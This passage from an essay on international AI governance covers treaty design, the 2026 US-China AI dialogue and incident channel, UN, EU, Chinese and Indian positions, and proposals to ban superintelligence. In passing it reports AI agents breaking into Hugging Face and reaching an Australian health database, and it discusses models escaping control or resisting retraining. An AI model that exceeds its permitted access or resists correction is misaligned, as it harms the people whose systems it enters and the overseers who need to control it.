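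Treaty drafters can partly remedy this by putting general duties in the main text and the numbers in an annex that the parties can change without ratifying the treaty again. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, the parties can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds them all. An AI treaty could let a technical committee propose a new threshold every six months. But a government could then be bound by a rule it had voted against, which is close to the "sacrifice of national self-determination" that Kratsios objects to. If every party had a veto instead, any one of them could keep an outdated threshold in place.

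The argument is therefore serious for thresholds and test methods, though how strong it is depends on whether four rival governments could agree on updates every few months. It is much weaker against a duty to warn other governments promptly about serious AI accidents or misuse (*incident notification*). A duty to report a model that escapes its developer's control would not need rewriting each time training methods improved.

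### Existing law and voluntary testing

Opponents also doubt that governments need new powers. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council, pointed out that Amodei and the other worried executives were themselves setting the pace of AI development. If they feared superintelligence, he wrote, they could "agree not to build it". The US government can also act without a new AI law. By September it had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump boasted of stopping the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The Commerce Department already tests models under voluntary agreements.

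Sacks is right that a company can slow down on its own, but it would lose customers and researchers to competitors that did not slow down. Even an agreement among all the American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Voluntary promises also have a mixed record, and some of the safety frameworks promised at Seoul are still missing. Harding's doubts about unenforceable promises from China apply to these promises too, although Washington can punish an American company in ways it cannot punish a Chinese one.

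India's government held a similar position until October 2026, when its technology minister called for a law. The best evidence on the question would be a case where a voluntary test found a serious danger and the developer had to choose between a profitable release and a long delay. If companies reliably chose the delay, a binding duty to test would add little.

### Entrenched companies and censorship

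In New Delhi, Kratsios warned that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" would protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he believed the world had abandoned for decades out of fear. He also thought centralised management in the name of safety would raise the danger of "tyrannical control".

The first worry is that a large company can spread the cost of lawyers, evaluators and reports over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up cannot. Trump has made nearly the opposite claim, that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules are unlikely both to help the leaders and to bankrupt them. A treaty could also spare small companies, as California's law largely does. The main barrier to entry at the frontier is already the price of computing power.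 Kratsios himself noted that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Compliance costs would have little effect on who could compete unless they came close to the cost of training a frontier model.

The worry about censorship has a firmer basis. China's safety assessments already check whether a chatbot respects "core socialist values". An international body with the power to define unsafe AI could come under pressure to adopt similar tests, and the American companies it supervised might then have to suppress political speech. Drafters could reduce the risk by listing the dangers the treaty covers, such as help with biological weapons, and by leaving enforcement to national authorities. The Council of Europe's convention, for example, creates no world regulator. But a list protects speech only if every party must consent to additions,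 and that requirement would make the treaty slower to update.

As an alternative to global rules, Kratsios offered other countries American technology that they could own and adapt, with help from US development and export finance agencies. In *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on 'Domination'*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) reply that this strategy treats allies as customers and is already driving governments to seek more control over their own data and infrastructure. The two run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for AI rules based on human rights. They note that the first Trump administration helped to create the OECD AI Principles, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. Because those principles are not legally binding, they are evidence that the administration accepted shared international standards, but not that it would have accepted a treaty.

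## The case for starting with the United States and China

The Trump administration rejects global rules on AI but is willing to negotiate with China alone. Some supporters of an agreement therefore want Washington and Beijing to agree first on a few dangers that threaten them both, and to let other governments join later.

Two governments have fewer interests to reconcile than a hundred, and the United States and China share some fears. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists four dangers that worry officials in very different political systems: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control. It notes that cooperation on civil aviation and nuclear safety also began with narrow, practical steps. The essay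 favors a compact among many countries, but a short list of dangers would also make talks between two countries easier.

Of the four dangers, mass manipulation is the least promising subject for a US-China agreement, because the two governments differ sharply over political speech. The other dangers are easier to agree on, since neither government wants a terrorist to make a pathogen or a runaway model to attack its power grid.

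### Geneva and Lima in 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials complained about US restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

Biden and Xi made more progress on one narrow point when they affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment with no means of verification, but both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

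### From Beijing to the White House

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formally set one up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that month that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

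Anthropic had recently given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first suspected hype, or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American companies could develop powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. But Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so she expects it to pursue safeguards and faster deployment together.

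On 20 September Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and said afterwards that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) adds that Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". China's commerce ministry later said that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had held a dialogue on AI before, but not within the trade talks.

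The proposal came at a tense moment. On 8 September three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation (training one model on another's answers). China called the accusation groundless.

Xi's state visit to Washington began three days after the New York meeting. On the morning of his talks with Xi, Trump said he expected no moves towards AI guardrails and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). In China's more ambitious account, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026). The visit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

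Late that night the White House announced two outcomes on AI in a fact sheet, and China published its own list the next day. Both texts include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The table compares the American wording, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

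| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Subject of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese list does not use the term. Trump uses it as a new name for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same technology. But researchers use *superintelligence* for AI far more capable than any human. An American official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could therefore argue that the model involved was not superintelligent and so was not covered. The Chinese wording leaves less room for this argument.

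Both outcomes are political commitments. The governments agreed to set up a channel, but neither text requires them to report anything through it.

### From the White House to Shenzhen

Bessent described the purpose of the talks more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the SI Dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

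A Chinese account of the agenda was more specific. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations. This person said that time had been short in September, so the two countries planned to take up concrete questions in November. The article suggested that they first define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. A provision on failure to report would make the arrangement more like a treaty, and Bessent's exchange of best practices would not need one.

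Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This official account does not mention guardrails, the AI Dialogue or military AI.

The reported understanding on military AI comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from him. In one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." In the other, both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." A ship's gun that uses AI to fire automatically at incoming missiles would break the first rule but not the second. It is also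 unclear whether a person would have to approve each attack or could just switch the system on.

The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

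### What the two governments have left open

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described it as set for that month. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so American officials may count the leaders' conversation there as part of it. That would meet the deadline without the detailed work set out in the Chinese account. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

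The "minimum guardrails" that some headlines described as an agreement come from a remark by Trump and do not yet refer to any particular rule. He told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi thought it was "good to have at least minimum guardrails," but that "we didn't get into the definition," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

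The incident channel is more concrete, but the governments have not publicly settled how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* adds that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Suppose a Chinese company's model escapes from a test and breaks into an American software firm, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Under the American proposal of 20 September, the incident would count only if it could affect national security, and Chinese officials might decide that it could not. The GCSP essay suggests a broader definition, covering any autonomous cyberattack that causes harm, and a reporting window of about 72 hours. China would then have to send a warning.

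How quickly a government could act on the warning would depend partly on who was on duty to receive it. The Treasury has led the American side of the talks, but other agencies defend American networks. If the warning reached an economic official at night, the attack might spread before anyone acted. The two governments would also need to decide whether the recipient could ask for technical records and whether it had to keep the warning secret. A government that expected its warnings to appear in the press or lead to sanctions would send fewer of them.

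Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the channel could work without much trust, because it only requires both sides to recognize that they are vulnerable. Agreeing in advance on contact points and types of incident would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies agreed that the channel would be easy to set up but doubted that the governments would use it well. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

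Harjani also pointed out that the plan leaves out private companies. This is a serious gap on the American side, where companies run most of the models in question. Only state law requires frontier developers to report incidents, so the federal government may have no legal right to learn about the accidents it has offered to warn China about.

### Subjects that rivals can discuss safely

Researchers and former officials had been discussing these questions unofficially for years. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its participants have compiled a shared glossary of AI terms. Leading scientists from China and the West have also met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao,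 both Turing Award winners, proposed "red lines" under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its developers.

These participants can speak more freely than officials because they do not commit their governments to anything. For the same reason, their red lines are poor evidence of what either government would sign. The red lines do show that technical experts on both sides can agree on which dangers to discuss. Participants in such talks told Yuyuan Tantian after the September summit that the chances of official cooperation had improved over the previous few months.

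Officials have to be more careful, because safety research can help a rival. In a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues asked whether cooperation in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They judged that shared protocols and research on *verification*, or how parties check that the others comply, may be suitable for cooperation.

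Governments can share testing protocols more easily than the tests themselves. One government can tell another how long to test a model, how independent the testers should be and which results should delay a release, without disclosing anything about its own models. But a good test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons shows which steps an amateur finds hardest, and a list of successful cyberattacks would help attackers. Some methods for controlling models are also sensitive, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful to an army.

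Bessent's proposal to exchange best practices for testing is on the safer side of this line, and both countries have practices to share. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The GCSP essay, which describes the order, also reports that the Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires tests for extreme risks before release. The two governments could compare these procedures without exchanging any models. Abiri would go further and have the next talks address what developers must do before they release a system.

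### A first step or a substitute

George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks the alert system "sets a precedent that other countries may follow." If the United States and China agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident, other governments could adopt their definition, and neither country could easily object to it later. Negotiations on a wider treaty would then start with one of the hardest terms already settled.

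But the two governments appear to want different things from the talks. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that more countries should have a voice in discussions of AI, while the Trump administration may think the SI Dialogue is all the international cooperation it needs.

The dialogue also has to last long enough for others to join, which the Geneva talks did not. The new talks depend heavily on trade relations. Bessent negotiates over both AI and tariffs, and China's commerce ministry treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks. This gives the dialogue regular meetings and senior officials' attention, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it. Competition could also interrupt it, since Washington is still tightening chip controls. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe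 but that their rivalry makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together."

An incident channel alone is unlikely to replace a treaty, because it places no duties on developers. A bilateral deal would be more likely to replace one if the United States and China also agreed on how to test models or who may use the most capable ones, because they would then have less reason to reopen those terms for the EU and India.

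The EU would mainly lose influence over definitions. If the United States and China defined a serious incident more narrowly than the EU does, their definition could become the international norm, although the AI Act would still apply in the EU market.

India has more to lose. It has no law that requires frontier developers to report to it, so it would depend more on warnings from other governments. The GCSP essay says that India and many developing countries care most about who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. The protocol Bessent described in May was aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors, but India would have no say if the two powers later extended it to other users. The reported military understanding leaves India out too, although India has nuclear weapons and a disputed border with China. India would benefit if China kept humans involved in its military decisions,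 but it would have no right to ask for evidence.

Leaving out the EU would also weaken the channel. The AI Act's reporting duty may give Brussels a clearer legal right than Washington has to learn about an accident at an American company. The US and China could keep their talks bilateral and still do three things the September texts don't provide for: publish their definition of a serious incident, exchange alerts with the AI Office, and warn any other country whose networks were in danger.

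## The case for an agreement open to all countries

Supporters of an agreement open to all countries have two objections to rules that the United States and China make alone. The first is that some 190 other governments would have to live with definitions and limits they had no part in writing, which weakens the rules' legitimacy. The second is about safety, because AI accidents already reach countries outside the talks. On 23 September 2026, two days before Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The two powers' September texts would not entitle Australia to a warning about such an incident.

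Governments could negotiate such an agreement in the United Nations, where all 193 members would take part from the start, or a smaller group could draft a convention that any country may join later. Supporters disagree about which route to take and about what the agreement is for. UN officials want a common process, while the EU wants the kind of safety testing its own law already requires. China wants itself and developing countries to have a larger say in the rules. India mainly wants access to the technology.

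### Access to American models

Europe and India have a practical reason to want a say, since the US government can withdraw the American models they use. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a US export control decision. Asked in the Dutch parliament about reports that the company had cut off people who were not US citizens, Aerdts (2026), a state secretary at the economics ministry, replied in August that all users had lost access. Aerdts also confirmed that Europeans had lost it because of a domestic American decision that they had no say in and could not appeal.

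The ban was temporary, but it interrupted European plans for cyber defence. Mythos can find unknown security flaws in software and chain them together, and the EU had been negotiating access to it for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. Five days after the cut-off, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told G7 leaders and technology executives that Europe and the United States would both gain if Europeans could safely use the best models.

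If all users lost access, a treaty rule against discrimination would not have helped. A duty to give notice, explain the decision and consult the governments affected would have helped more. A guaranteed right of access would go too far, because a government that discovers a dangerous ability in a released model must be able to withdraw the model quickly.

European politicians responded partly by trying to depend less on the US. On 16 June two members of the Dutch parliament, Klos and Dassen (2026), proposed in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* that the government work with European partners to build up the computing power, research and talent needed for frontier models. In September, in a joint text published by the Dutch government (2026), France and the Netherlands called for European action on developing such models and on access to them.

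The EU also moved closer to Washington in late June, when it joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, summarises a July discussion in which participants said that many of the initiative's members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. The cut-off strengthened the argument for shared rules, but it also gave governments a reason not to annoy the United States, which opposes such rules.

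### The United Nations

The UN has two new bodies for AI, a scientific panel and a forum for governments. Neither can make rules.

Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel estimated that only about a tenth of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is outside the US and China. It also found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. It warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence.

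The forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. The US sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate ends with that session.

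AI safety reached the Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting that France convened. The French argument was that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes what the four invited experts and executives asked for:

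- Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels through which governments and infrastructure operators could share threats.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common tests, ways to verify commitments and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.
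- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full records of what their AI agents do. He also wanted wider use of open-source AI.

All four wanted better reporting of incidents. Their agreement carries some weight because OpenAI's models had broken into Delangue's company in July. But Altman and Amodei do not speak for the whole industry. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The Council also may not have heard from any Chinese developer. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek and Moonshot would brief the Council, but Xinhua names neither among the speakers.

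The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on every member state. But the US, China and Russia can each veto its decisions, so even this route depends on the two AI powers, the US and China. Michael Kratsios told the meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each country to decide its own controls and any dialogue to be based on consensus.

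Secretary-General António Guterres still pressed for more. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported his warning in September that isolated, voluntary and unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem. On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He said they could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

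Guterres did not say whether his "framework" for AI risks should be a treaty or a political commitment, though in the same speech he asked for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

His deadline is short for diplomacy and long for the technology. If agents' capacity kept doubling every four to seven months, it would grow over those twelve months by a factor of between

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

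The Dialogue has only one session scheduled in that time, and Guterres himself leaves office at the end of 2026.

The participants in the Brookings discussion expected little from the General Assembly unless the US and China first cooperated on specific matters, such as incidents involving open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On this view, US-China cooperation could make a UN agreement more likely. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate the many existing efforts rather than write new rules.

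### The European Union and its partners

The EU asked for little at the Geneva meeting. In its statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it supported independent scientific evidence and warned against a race to the bottom, but did not propose a treaty or common testing rules.

In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, von der Leyen went further and argued in her annual policy speech for a more measured pace of frontier AI development, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She also promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that sceptics in the European Parliament pointed out that most leading AI developers are based elsewhere. The Commission can keep an unsafe model out of the EU market, but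 it cannot control how fast an American company trains the next one.

Von der Leyen also signed a joint statement that Norway and Finland published on 21 September. The text, available on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had signatories from 20 countries and the Commission at its launch. The number of countries rose to 21 the next day and to about 30 by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

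The signatories of the Call for Control asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", but did not say who would make the testing mandatory. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models pass agreed levels of capability. This is the closest a large group of leaders has come to endorsing international oversight of frontier AI, though they committed only to exploring it.

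*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the US, China, India, Britain, France and Japan were missing from the list of signatories on 22 September. France, Britain and Japan then joined the Paris Call of 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral but not Google or Meta. Finland, France and the Netherlands signed, but no EU institution did.

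The companies that signed the Paris Call committed to disclose their models' abilities and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut models down, "including during training and internal use". This second promise covers unreleased models, which most of the AI Act's duties do not. Other promises are looser, since developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and the signatories will only explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents "would help". The text sets no deadlines or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA said that it lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

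An international duty to test AI models would suit the EU, whose law already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. The duty would change little in Europe and would put competitors elsewhere under similar rules. The EU's support for testing is therefore weaker evidence of what a government would give up for an agreement.

The G20 may offer another forum in 2027, when Britain leads it. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that he wanted a single set of global standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The G20 is much smaller than the UN and includes the US, the EU, China and India. But it works by consensus, and its leaders' declarations are political rather than legal commitments.

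### China's multilateral proposals

China presents itself as the great power that wants every country to take part in AI governance. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which supports the UN as the main channel and calls for risk testing and the sharing of information about threats. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization there, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. According to Asia Times (2026), 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China at the 2026 conference. These may be the 29 signatories other than China.

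The new organisation is more useful to China as a sign of support than as a source of safety rules. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it was largely about appearances. They suggested that China had done more for other countries by releasing open-weight models. China's economic planning agency also published a cooperation plan in Shanghai covering eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

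At the Security Council, Ambassador Fu Cong said that all countries should be free to choose their AI technology, and he criticised unnamed powers for forming cliques and seeking "digital hegemony". The principle of free choice would appeal to a government that lost access to Fable 5 in June. It also serves China's interests, because a rule against withholding technology would undermine American chip controls. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, accused Washington of using the US-China talks to push rules that would lock other countries into a permanent disadvantage.

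China's organisation could also divide the countries it is meant to bring together. It is outside the UN and tentatively headquartered in Shanghai, while Washington is recruiting countries for Pax Silica. Several participants in the Brookings discussion worried that the two initiatives would push AI governance towards two rival camps. A country that joined one for access to its models might hesitate to accept safety standards from the other.

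### India's priorities

India wants the UN to be the main forum, but it does not put safety first. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told the Geneva meeting that responsible governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse. He added that developing countries could not take part meaningfully until they had closed their "glaring capacity gaps", according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He also called the Dialogue a "deciding forum", although it has no decision-making power.

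Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar has made similar points. In September he told a meeting of developing countries that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026). On 3 December he said that AI would reshape the global order and make national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial (Hindustan Times, *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships*, 2026).

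Capacity here includes computing power as well as skills. For now, India must get most of its advanced chips and the strongest models from abroad. If the June cut-off applied to everyone, as Aerdts said, Indian users lost the two Anthropic models along with Europeans. India therefore has reason to seek both a UN agreement that protects access and good relations with the countries that control that access. In October, its technology minister called on the leading AI countries to agree on shared principles, a proposal that fits this approach because it did not depend on the UN.

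India could accept testing duties with little difficulty while few of its companies train frontier models. A limit on training compute would be harder to accept because it could stop Indian companies from catching up. Indian negotiators would probably ask for computing power or guaranteed access in return. Shared regional pools of GPUs are one possible way to provide this. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed that governments, businesses and charities fund such pools, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

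### Does breadth weaken the rules?

Critics expect a universal agreement to require only what its most reluctant member will accept. Events in 2026 are consistent with this concern. Every UN member took part in the Geneva Dialogue, but some participants found the discussion abstract. The Call for Control is more specific, but the US, China and India did not join when it was published. The US, the EU, China and India all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which relies on voluntary measures.

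Breadth may not be the cause, however. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI whatever the size of the forum, so it would also refuse a negotiation among only the four. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed the Call for Control alongside Germany and Canada, which weakens the idea that developing countries would dilute safety rules.

Those signatories give up little, though. Nearly all the computing for frontier models takes place in the US and China, so a Kenyan leader who supports mandatory testing places no burden on a Kenyan company. The better test of a text is whether governments will accept it for their own developers.

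The concessions needed in a universal negotiation depend partly on its voting rule. Under consensus, which Russia wants, a single government can block a clause. If a two-thirds majority were enough, 129 of the UN's 193 members could adopt a strict treaty over American and Chinese objections. But a treaty binds only the governments that ratify it, so its rules for testing frontier models could end up applying only in countries that train hardly any.

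Such a treaty might still have some effect if its members closed their markets to untested models, as the EU can already do. A few dozen countries with large economies could make testing worthwhile for American companies. But members would lose some of the best models, and the June cut-off showed how much European governments dislike that.

Amodei's proposal to the Council suggests how to combine broad membership with strict rules. All countries could ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons and agree on when to report an incident. Detailed tests would apply only where companies train frontier models. Poorer countries could get help with computing power and expertise in return for joining, much as the ozone treaty gave them money to comply. This would give India a reason to sign, but it would do less to persuade the US and China, whose developers would face most of the tests.

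### China's position and inspection

China supports global rules, but it is unclear whether it would let outsiders check its models. Press accounts of Fu's speech mention no offer to admit foreign inspectors. Xinhua reports that he stressed development and security together. The signatories of the Call for Control wanted an institution that could enable verification, but China was not among them at the launch.

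Chinese officials and institutes have shown more interest in cooperation that leaves the checking to each country. In July, a research academy under China's industry ministry invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and their capacity to evaluate models. According to Zhang, Chinese authorities published a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, with an updated list of risks. China could therefore probably accept common definitions of incidents, and perhaps a shared test protocol that Chinese evaluators would run themselves, though the other parties would then have to trust the results.

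Inspections of laboratories or data centres would be harder, though not impossible, to reconcile with Fu's emphasis on each country's freedom to choose its technology. China already admits international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it chose to join.

China's open-weight models make part of the problem easier. American or Indian researchers can download a Chinese model and test it without asking Beijing, which they cannot do with a closed American model. But they can do this only after release, when it is too late to recall a dangerous model, and they cannot test models that a company or a state laboratory keeps for itself. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw Chinese developers moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure, so outsiders may have to wait longer to examine the strongest models.

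China has not yet had to choose between supporting global rules and keeping control of its own laboratories. As long as the United States refuses any global regime, China can endorse one without saying whether it would admit inspectors. A proposal for inspections on equal terms in both countries would force China to answer, but the United States would first have to accept inspections on its own soil.

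## The case for a treaty that limits the most capable AI

Shared tests and alerts help only while people can still correct a dangerous model or switch it off. Some researchers and politicians doubt that anyone could do this with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They want governments to agree not to build it until developers can show it is safe.

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. On 20 September 2026, four days before Xi came to the White House, US Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. He compared the proposed treaty to the nuclear arms agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev. Three days later, Miotti (2026) argued in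 *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for another "warning shot".

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have already written a full draft of such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 articles with a commentary on each.

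Supporters of a treaty argue that because training, rather than a programmer, determines a model's behaviour, developers cannot read its goals from its parameters or predict with certainty how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Developers can usually retrain a current model that misbehaves, but a superintelligent model with the same fault might stop them from doing so, whichever country had built it.

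There is good evidence, including the break-in at Hugging Face, that developers cannot yet make models behave reliably. The claim that a more capable model would permanently escape control, however, is a prediction. A 2023 survey asked researchers at leading AI conferences what would happen if AI came to outperform people at every task. 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, while most put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance would justify a halt, possibly for decades.

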